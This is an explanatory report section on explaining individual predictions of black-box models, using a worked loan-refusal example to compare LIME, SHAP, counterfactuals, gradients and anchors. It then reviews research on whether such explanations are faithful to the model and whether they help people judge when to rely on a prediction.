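Unlike a scorecard, a deep network doesn't assign separate points to each feature. Engineers can still find out how a feature affects the score by changing it and running the model again. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all use this idea, but they change the data in different ways and can give different explanations for the same refusal.

### One refusal, four scores

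Suppose a bank's model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 for how likely she is to repay, so a high score is good, unlike the risk score of 0.794 in the earlier example. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.55. One applicant with a low income and a missed payment scores 0.30, so the bank refuses her.

An engineer picks a reference applicant to compare her with, someone who has a higher income, no missed payment and a score of 0.80, but is otherwise identical. The engineer then runs the model on two mixed records, one with her income and the reference applicant's payment history, and the other with the reference applicant's income and her payment history.

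| Income | Missed payment | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's | None | 0.80 | Approve |
| Real applicant's | None | 0.65 | Approve |
| Reference applicant's | One | 0.60 | Approve |
| Real applicant's | One | 0.30 | Refuse |

The real applicant's income alone lowers the reference score by 0.15, and her missed payment alone lowers it by 0.20. Together they lower it by 0.50, which is 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects, because a low income lowers the score more in this model when the applicant has also missed a payment. Nothing in the model assigns this extra 0.15 to either feature, and the methods give different numbers mainly because they treat it differently.

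### LIME: imitating the model near one case

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It needs only the model's outputs, and it imitates the model near one case with something simple enough to read. The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues published works like this:

1. Describe the case with on/off features that people understand. For a text, a feature could be whether a certain word is present, even if the model uses something much harder to read. For a photograph, it could be whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out.
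2. Make altered copies of the case by switching off features at random.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the model's outputs, so that it matches best on the copies with large weights. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the explanation

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]

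Here x is the case, f is the black-box model and G is a family of simple models, such as weighted sums. "Argmin" means the member g of that family that makes the expression in brackets smallest. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity if g uses more than K features, which rules out long explanations. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

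The sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy appears twice, as z in the form that the model takes as input, and as z′, a list of ones and zeros recording which features are on. The weight π(z) measures closeness:

π(z) = e^(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

In the loan example, switching a feature off can mean replacing the applicant's value with the reference applicant's. If D² is the number of replaced features and σ² is about 1.44, each replacement halves the weight. The applicant's own record then has a weight of 1, the two records with one replaced value have ½ each, and the reference applicant's record has ¼. There are only four possible records, so the engineer can use them all instead of sampling.

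With these weights, the best coefficient for a feature is an average of its effect alongside the applicant's other feature and its effect alongside the reference applicant's. The first effect counts for two thirds because its records have twice the weight:

income: ⅔ × (0.30 − 0.60) + ⅓ × (0.65 − 0.80) = −0.25

missed payment: ⅔ × (0.30 − 0.65) + ⅓ × (0.60 − 0.80) = −0.30

The fitted model starts from a constant of about 0.867 and subtracts 0.25 for the applicant's income and 0.30 for her missed payment. It gives her about 0.317 when her real score is 0.30, and it gives the reference applicant 0.867 when the real score is 0.80. The error is smaller near the applicant, which is what LIME is designed to achieve.

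The coefficients describe how the score responds to each feature among records like hers. The engineer decides what counts as "like hers" by choosing σ. If each replacement cut a record's weight to a tenth, the coefficients would be about −0.29 and −0.34. If all four records had the same weight, they would be −0.225 and −0.275. Nothing about the model or the applicant shows which pair is correct.

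Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this form of explanation can't capture some of a model's behaviour. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", switching patches on and off won't reveal why, because the tint covers the whole picture. A weighted sum also approximates the model poorly if the score curves sharply even among very similar cases. LIME can estimate this error from the copies it makes and report it to the user. In the 2016 tests, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a model of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 copies. Explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes.

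### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied his method to predictions under the name SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". The features are the players, and the change in the score is the payoff. Other researchers had already explained predictions with Shapley values. The paper showed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a starting value plus one number for each feature.

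Shapley's solution is to add the features one at a time, record how much each one changes the score, and average the results over all possible orders. Two features can come in two orders:

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.65 − 0.80 = −0.15 | 0.30 − 0.65 = −0.35 |
| Missed payment first | 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 | 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 |
| Average | −0.225 | −0.275 |

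The averages add up to −0.50, the change from 0.80 to 0.30. Each feature gets its separate effect plus half of the extra 0.15.

For any number of features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, and M is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest are "absent", which in the loan example means that they have the reference applicant's values. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when feature i joins S. The first bracket uses factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that it is the probability that a random order puts exactly the members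 of S before i. With two features, it is always ½.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values combine the following properties, once v is fixed:

- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the contributions add up to the model's actual score.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the case being explained gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes as much as before or more, whatever the other features are, its value doesn't fall.

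The LIME-style numbers fail local accuracy because they add up to 0.317 instead of 0.30. This is a good argument for Shapley values among people who already agree on what v(S) should mean, but it isn't a reason to choose any particular v(S). The equal split of the extra 0.15 is also a rule for sharing credit, and the network doesn't make this split when it computes the score.

Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's fitting procedure produce Shapley values, a method they called Kernel SHAP. A copy with k of its M features switched on gets the weight

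(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. When k is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero and the weight becomes infinite. In the loan example, this forces the fit to pass exactly through 0.80 for the reference applicant and 0.30 for the real one, so the two coefficients must add up to −0.50. The two mixtures have equal weights, and the best fit misses each of them by 0.075. The coefficients are again −0.225 and −0.275.

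An exact calculation needs a score for every possible set of features. Two features need four scores, but the 60-feature network from the start of this report would need 2⁶⁰, more than a billion billion. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above about 20 features. Software usually samples some of the orders or sets instead, though the TreeSHAP method can quickly calculate exact values for models made of decision trees.

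A scorecard needs none of this, because a feature earns the same points whatever values the other features take, so the order makes no difference. In the earlier American example, the Shapley values are the shortfalls of 5 and 55 points if the reference is the average of the people who only just passed.

Shapley values explain why she scored 0.30 when the reference applicant scored 0.80, but they don't show what would happen if she changed one thing. With the reference applicant's income, she would have scored 0.60, because that change would have removed the whole penalty for the combination. Income's Shapley value of 0.225 includes only half of that penalty. She might add it to her score, get 0.525, and wrongly conclude that a higher income alone wouldn't have been enough for approval.

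### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that brings approval

A counterfactual explanation answers her question directly. To find the smallest change that leads to a chosen score, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, solve

argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is an altered version, and f(x′) is the model's score for that version. The target score is y′, which is 0.55 in the loan example, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the real and altered data. λ sets the weight given to missing the target relative to that distance.

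A computer starts with a random x′ and adjusts it step by step to make the expression in brackets smaller. It then raises λ and repeats this until the score is close enough to the target. Engineers train networks in much the same way, but here the computer adjusts the input instead of the weights. Different random starts can lead to different counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several.

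At least two changes would each have been enough to get the refused applicant approved. With the reference applicant's income she would have scored 0.60, and without the missed payment she would have scored 0.65.

She may not need to earn as much as the reference applicant to get the loan. Suppose she earns €30,000 and the reference applicant earns €42,000. If her score rises evenly from 0.30 to 0.60 over that range, it reaches 0.55 at €40,000. The bank could then tell her, "With an income of €40,000, you would have got the loan."

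Whether this or the missed payment is the *smallest* change depends on how the bank measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where xₖ and x′ₖ are the old and new values of feature k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between people's values for that feature and the middle value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people differ a lot on the feature anyway. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to understand.

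If the MAD of income is €8,000, a rise of €10,000 counts as 1.25. The formula can't be used for missed payments if most applicants have none, because the MAD is then zero, so the bank has to choose a scale itself. If the bank counts one missed payment as 1, that is the smallest change, but if it counts one as 2, the rise in income is smaller.

Wachter and colleagues show how badly a poor measure can work. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a measure that ignored the features' different scales, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, though the scale normally ends at 4. With the MAD measure, it left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9. For both black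 students in the example, the counterfactual also changed their race to white. Students can't change their race, but the result showed that the model's predictions depended on it.

A counterfactual describes what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan. It doesn't measure how much each feature contributed to the rejection. The search for a counterfactual also treats the features as independent, so the result may include a higher income without the change of job that would bring it. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification partly because a person can use a counterfactual to look for wrong data in her file, and an error in one entry needn't affect the others.

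### Gradients and anchors

A gradient gives the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay the same. It is quick to compute for a neural network, and many saliency maps are pictures of gradients. But it describes how the score behaves only very close to the case. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that the gradient of a decision tree is almost always zero, because its score changes in steps and is flat between them. A larger change in the same feature could still reverse the decision. A variant, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference case to the real one, so that the features' contributions sum to the difference between the two scores.

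An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions almost always keep the prediction the same when the other features change. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) start with an empty rule and add conditions until at least 95% of the altered cases that fit it get the same prediction. They call this share the rule's precision. If several rules qualify, they prefer the one that applies to the most cases, which they call having the greatest coverage. In a model of loans from the website Lending Club, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan.

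In the bank's example, a rule that fixes only the applicant's low income has a precision of 50%, because the model refuses one of the two records that fit the rule and approves the other. A rule that fixes only the missed payment has the same precision, so the anchor needs both conditions. The anchor shows which facts were enough for a refusal, whereas the counterfactuals show that removing either fact would have prevented the refusal.

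### What it means to leave a feature out

LIME and SHAP both need scores for cases in which some features are absent, but most models can't process a record with blanks, so the software has to fill them in. It can copy the values from one reference case, as in the loan example, draw them at random from all past records, or draw them only from the records of people who match the applicant on the remaining features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the third method, but Kernel SHAP usually uses the second because it is simpler to calculate.

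The difference can decide whether an explanation reveals discrimination. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of a hiring model that recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability. In the example, all the good lifters are men, and 90% of applicants are men, so the average score is 0.9. A man who lifts well scores 1, and the explanation must account for the 0.1 by which he exceeds the average.

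If the software fills in an absent gender at random, the man's lifting changes nothing and his gender gets the whole 0.1. If the software uses only people who match him, his lifting alone raises the expected score to 1, because every good lifter is a man. His gender alone does too. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.05. A reader of this explanation would think the model used lifting as much as gender, when it uses only gender.

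Random replacement is better for finding out what a model uses, but it can create records that no applicant could have. For example, a credit file may contain a person's card balance, her credit limit and the percentage of the limit used. If the software replaces only one of these, the three figures no longer agree. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, avoid this by replacing all three together as a block. With six blocks, they need only 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant. However, the result doesn't show whether the lender should give the high balance or the low limit as the reason for refusal.

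### Compared with whom?

The reference applicant in the loan example had a higher income and a clean record. Suppose the engineer instead chooses someone with the refused applicant's income and no missed payment as the reference. That person's score in the table of four scores is 0.65. Replacing the income now changes nothing, whichever feature is replaced first, so its Shapley value is zero. The missed payment lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.30, so it accounts for the entire difference of −0.35. The LIME-style fit gives the same result.

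The model, the applicant and the refusal are the same, but income's share of the explanation has fallen from almost half to zero. Both explanations are correct. The first explains why she scored lower than a richer person with a clean record, and the second explains why she scored lower than someone with the same income. Sarpong and Commey find the same effect in a model that just multiplies two numbers, where changing the reference shifts the credit from an even split between the two features to all of it for one. The counterfactuals don't change, because the search for them doesn't use a reference applicant, though it does need a measure of distance.

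Engineers often compare a case with a group. Merrick and Taly prove that, if the software replaces features without regard to the ones that remain, the Shapley values are the average of those found by comparing the case with each member of the group separately. If the bank gave its two reference applicants equal weight, income would get −0.1125 and the missed payment −0.3125.

A feature's average contribution can hide its importance. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of how many bicycles people would rent in a certain hour. The hour of the day contributed close to zero on average, but it was the most important feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction compared with some hours and lowered it compared with others, and these effects cancelled out.

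Someone has to choose the group, even if only by accepting a default. SHAP software draws its replacement values from a background dataset, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that changing this dataset changes the quantity the software estimates. An all-black picture may be a reasonable reference for a photograph, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference. An income of zero, for example, is an extreme value rather than an absence of information. The paper adds that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

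Merrick and Taly propose choosing the comparison group to fit the question being asked. A rejected borrower usually wants to know how she differs from people who got a loan, so the lender should compare her only with approved applicants. They tested this on a Lending Club model that gave a high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, which was too high for approval.

| Feature | Contribution compared with all applicants | Contribution compared with accepted applicants |
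|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Debt compared with income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The recently opened accounts come first in both columns. But if the lender had compared the borrower with everyone, her debts, credit score and income would have seemed irrelevant.

An auditor looking for discrimination needs a different comparison, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) provides a suitable one. It replaces features that may stand in for age or another protected characteristic with the values of an advantaged group, to see whether the candidate would have scored differently as a member of that group. The paper also argues that comparing candidates with the average could make a model seem biased even if it used no protected information. That is wrong for a model that ignores a feature,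 because changing the feature's value doesn't change the score.

In American lending, the choice of comparison can change the reason a lender gives for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of her available credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, the missed payment contributed most to her lower score. They then compared her with people who had also only just passed but had records more like hers, including similar histories of missed payments. These people used 27% of their credit on average, and her credit use became the main reason for her lower score.

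This example covers one applicant in simulated data, so it doesn't show how often the main reason would change in practice. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may choose among several comparison groups, including people at or just above the passing score and all applicants. A lender could try several and report the reason it found most convenient, without any arithmetic errors. The applicant could notice this only if the lender also told her whom it had compared her with.

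## Are these explanations true to the model?

Worse, an explanation can also fail to match the model at all. This is hard to check because engineers don't already know what a deep network's prediction is based on. Researchers have therefore tested explanations indirectly, by scrambling networks to see whether the explanations change, building models whose predictions they could already explain, and comparing the results of different methods.

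### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should completely change a picture of what the network relies on. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, layer by layer from the output, and recomputed the maps after each step.

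Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients from deep inside the network to mark broad regions of an image. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's maps by Guided Backpropagation's, also failed.

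The researchers also trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, so a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. Such a network can memorise its training examples, but it does no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Anyone who saw only the map could have concluded that the network was working sensibly.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. As the researchers randomised blocks of layers, the pattern of positive and negative values in the explanation for a photograph of a bird lost any relation to the original almost at once, but the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the photograph remains visible in the explanation even when the gradients are noise.

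An edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in an image without using a model or training data, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. People often expect a good network to use the edges of an object, so they may accept such a picture as an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues warn that looking at a map is a poor way to judge it.

Later work suggests the test is less decisive than it looked. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

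Passing this test, which checks whether an explanation changes when the model's weights do, doesn't prove much either. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. A program that turned the weights into a pattern of meaningless dots would pass. Researchers still use the test and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a lot when the weights did, and treats this as evidence that they highlight the parts of an image the model actually uses.

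### Hiding a model that discriminates

Another way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model whose decision rule is known. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that made decisions based only on race or gender and then disguised them.

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of a case, and many of these copies look unlike any real person's record. Researchers built disguised models that discriminated against real people but behaved harmlessly on records that looked artificial. The explanations then largely described the harmless behaviour. The disguise worked on data about criminal defendants, crime in American communities, and German loan applicants. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP, whose values must add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score. That requirement tends to spread the credit over several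 features, so SHAP sometimes still ranked race or gender as the most important feature.

The experiment shows that a regulator can't clear a suspect lender by running standard explanation software on its model, though it doesn't show that an honest lender's explanations are wrong. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of manipulation, but a regulator could more simply compare outcomes by race, because the disguise hid the discrimination only in the explanations. In the data on defendants, the original model gave every Black defendant one answer and everyone else the other, and the disguised versions mostly did the same. An auditor comparing those outcomes would have noticed immediately, without explaining any predictions. Milder discrimination would be harder to prove this way, because a lender could argue that the groups differ in income or payment history.

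### When the methods disagree

An engineer can also compare several methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 usually applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They minded when two methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or gave a feature opposite signs, but they didn't expect the numbers to match. One recalled that a bankruptcy had counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

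The researchers then measured the disagreement. One of their measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

They also compared the signs and rankings that the methods gave to features. On a network trained to predict the risk scores of criminal defendants from only seven features, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where every word is a feature. For photographs, it depended on the size of the pieces being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole patches, ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

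Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is false. Suppose a lender uses a formula that anyone can read:

score = 0.10 + 0.01 × income in thousands of euros − 0.10 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of €30,000 and one missed payment scores 0.30. The gradient is 0.01 per €1,000 of income and −0.10 per missed payment, so missed payments rank first. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the applicant's own value, which gives 0.30 for income and −0.10 for missed payments, so income ranks first. Both rankings are true of the formula. The gradient shows how the score responds to one more unit of each feature, while gradient × input shows how much each feature contributes to this applicant's score. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods disagreed strongly in all their tests on tabular data, which is expected because they measure different things.

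Problems arise when people treat both lists as answers to the same question about what was "important" and have to pick one. The researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, compared with 7.0% for gradient × input. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how new it was. Another third were that the explanation matched their intuition.

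Choosing explanations by intuition is risky because an engineer could discard the ones that expose a shortcut. A data scientist who expected a pneumonia model to treat asthma as a risk factor, for example, might have rejected a faithful explanation showing that it didn't.

The paper's most quoted finding is that 86% of practitioners settled disagreements by arbitrary rules or didn't know how to settle them. The result is plausible, but it comes from a tiny sample, the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

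*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds by training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. It treats explanations as one of several debugging signals and takes no position on their value. Greater agreement could spare engineers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### What a Shapley value leaves open

These experiments tested particular methods on particular models, and a better method might have done better. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies to a whole family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The methods in this family share two properties:

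- **Completeness:** another name for local accuracy, which requires the features' numbers to add up to the difference in scores.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's number depends only on its own function.

Both sound desirable. Can such numbers show what the model would do if one feature changed a little? An applicant who is thinking of raising her income needs to know this, and so does an engineer checking whether a watermark affects a diagnosis.

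The applicant from the previous section earns €30,000, has one missed payment and scores 0.30. Someone who earns €42,000 and has also missed one payment scores 0.60. Income is the only difference between them, so its Shapley value for the first applicant is 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. In one possible model, the score rises evenly between the two incomes, and an extra €3,000 takes her to 0.375. In another, the score first drops to 0.25 at €33,000 and then climbs to 0.60. Income has the same Shapley value in both models, but the extra €3,000 helps her in one and hurts her in the other.

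Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. An engineer sees only the attribution and has to guess whether a small rise in a feature would raise the score. Call the probability that she recognises a model in which it does her specificity, and the probability that she recognises a model in which it doesn't her sensitivity, taking the worst case over all the models she might face. A perfect test has a total of 2. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The theorem is that, with any complete and linear method,

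specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so she may do no better than with the coin. The proof rests on a more general version of the income example. For any attribution value and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both.

The theorem applies only to models, such as neural networks, that are flexible enough for a feature's effect to change between the applicant and the comparison cases. It doesn't hold for a scorecard, where a feature has the same effect everywhere.

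Worst cases may be rare, so the researchers also looked at averages. In a simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit applications. For a sample of test cases, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the score changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images no method did much better than chance.

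Shapley values can still be correct, because they measure something other than what the engineer wants to know. But people do use them to answer questions like hers. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. A zero can also arise when a feature has strong effects that cancel out, as those of the hour of the day did in the bicycle example.

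*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together, which supports treating a card balance, its limit and the percentage used as one group.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five runs at random points would have about a 92% chance of detecting such an effect. If ten features can change together, she needs roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. That is practical for many models, since LIME already used 5,000 runs for one explanation in 2016, but the number of runs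 needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues, in the latest version of their paper (November 2026), ask a broader question, which is whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's behaviour that the prediction alone didn't. Their definition starts with F, the set of all models that the applicant considers possible given what she knows. She then learns her score, which rules out every model that would have scored her differently. If f is the real model and x₀ is her record, the models left are

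F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

Next she receives an explanation E, which rules out every model that would have come with a different one:

F_explain = { g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

Nearly any explanation rules out something, so this alone is too weak a standard. Günther and colleagues therefore draw a random sample S of other cases and look at all the combinations of scores that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that it removes at least one combination:

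P( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

An explanation can be faithful to the model without being informative. "The bank refused you because your score was 0.30" is faithful, but the applicant already had the score.

Now suppose the explanation is a gradient. The applicant learns that her score is 0.30 and that it is rising by 0.025 per €1,000 at her present income. At least two models fit. If t is her extra income in thousands of euros, they are

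Model A: 0.30 + 0.025t

Model B: 0.30 + 0.025t − 0.002t²

| Income | Score in Model A | Score in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| €32,000 | 0.35 | 0.342 |
| €35,000 | 0.425 | 0.375 |
| €40,000 | 0.55 (approved) | 0.35 (refused) |

Both models give her the same prediction and explanation, but if she found a job that paid €40,000, she would get the loan only under Model A. Although Model B is an odd way to judge borrowers, she couldn't rule it out without knowing something about the bank's model that the explanation didn't include.

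The negative theorem generalises this example. If F contains all differentiable functions, which roughly means all smooth curves, gradients are completely uninformative. The researchers prove this by taking any model that gives her the right score, whatever it does elsewhere, and bending it in a tiny region around her record until its gradient there is right. If the region is small enough, it contains none of the sampled cases, so their scores stay the same.

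Limiting the gradient's size doesn't help. Suppose she knows that the score never changes by more than 0.05 per €1,000. Her score at €35,000 must then lie between 0.05 and 0.55. Learning that the gradient at €30,000 is 0.025 leaves that range almost unchanged, because the curve could rise or fall steeply right after that point.

The positive theorem adds a limit on curvature, which is how fast the gradient itself can change. If it changes by at most β per €1,000, the score after a rise of t can differ from the straight-line forecast by at most

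(β / 2) × t²

With β = 0.001, the forecast for €35,000 is 0.425 and the largest possible error is 0.0125. The explanation narrows the range from 0.05–0.55 to about 0.41–0.44. It also rules out Model B, whose gradient changes by 0.004 per €1,000.

Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for other methods. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth is limited. A counterfactual is uninformative for complex models if it is merely some record that the model would approve. If it is guaranteed to be the closest such record, it is informative, because every smaller change must then lead to a refusal. In practice, the software searches for a close record without that guarantee. Collecting more explanations doesn't make the uninformative methods informative, since the proofs hold for any finite number of explanations.

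### How much the theorems prove

The theorems by Günther and colleagues cover tabular data, so they don't settle the matter for images or text. They also concern whole classes of models, and an explanation fails if even a contrived model in the class could fit it. A bank trains its model rather than picking one at random from all smooth curves, and training may favour simpler curves. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that this is why gradients did fairly well on some of their tabular datasets.

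The definition is also very demanding. Some models just add up a separate function of each feature, and for these SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to the score exactly, apart from a constant. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is still uninformative for these models if the functions can be arbitrarily complex, because we can't infer anything certain about anyone else's score from one applicant's contributions. An applicant who only wants to know why she was refused might still be satisfied with hers. Explanations can also be strong evidence without giving certainty. If a thousand of them all gave the postcode a large weight, an auditor would have good reason to investigate, even though some strange model could have produced them while making little use of postcodes for other applicants. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of probabilistic reasoning to future work.

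People who defend explanations added afterwards can therefore accept the theorems and still use the methods. Günther and colleagues say that explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps this way, as a source of suspicions to test. But this defence doesn't cover maps that stay the same when the network changes, because they can't help anyone find out what is wrong with it.

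Defenders can also try to restore the guarantees. A bank could limit the depth of its trees, or train a network whose gradient can't change quickly, and tell applicants about the limit. Günther and colleagues show that the bank could also leave the model as it is and add a guarantee to each explanation. The guarantee would state how far from the applicant's record the gradient stays stable and how much it can vary within that distance. Gradients are then informative even if the model is complicated elsewhere. But someone has to establish that the guarantee is true, and for some applicants the gradient may be stable only over a few euros of income.

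The researchers conjecture that useful local explanations are available for every case only if the model is already simple. If they are right, the theorems strengthen the case for computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's call to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. The theorems matter less to an engineer at the bank, who can rerun the model at €40,000 and see within seconds whether it behaves like Model A or Model B. The applicant can't do this unless the bank lets her, so she depends far more on the explanation being right.

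## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on a prediction?

An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a prediction and still be useless to the person reading it. A loan officer, for example, must decide whether to follow the model on each application, and an explanation helps him only if it improves those decisions. Researchers have measured whether explanations make people trust a model more, make better decisions, or catch more of the model's errors, and they can find one of these effects without the others.

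Suppose the officer handles 100 applications and the model is right about 80 of them. Some explanations might only make the model more convincing, while others might help him tell the 80 correct predictions from the 20 wrong ones.

| | Correct predictions he follows (of 80) | Wrong predictions he follows (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 68 | 12 | 76 |
| Convincing explanations | 76 | 17 | 79 |
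| Informative explanations | 76 | 4 | 92 |

The convincing explanations raise his accuracy, but he catches 3 of the model's 20 errors instead of 8. He would have made 80 correct decisions if he had followed the model every time without reading anything. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that many positive results are hard to interpret because participants can improve just by deferring to an AI that is much more accurate than they are.

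A better measure is how much more often people follow correct predictions than wrong ones. Without explanations, the officer follows 85% of the correct predictions and 60% of the wrong ones, a difference of 25 points. The convincing explanations reduce the difference to 10 points, and the informative ones increase it to 75.

Asking people how much they trust a model also isn't enough to show whether explanations help them judge when to rely on it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, measures trust and reliance separately, partly because people may follow a system too often by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision.

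### A one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups saw predictions from a model that used either two or eight features, with or without its full formula. A fifth group had no model. The four versions made the same predictions for all but one unusual apartment, so any differences between those groups on the other apartments had to come from how the model was presented.

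People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They also said they were slightly more confident in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although doing so would have made them more accurate.

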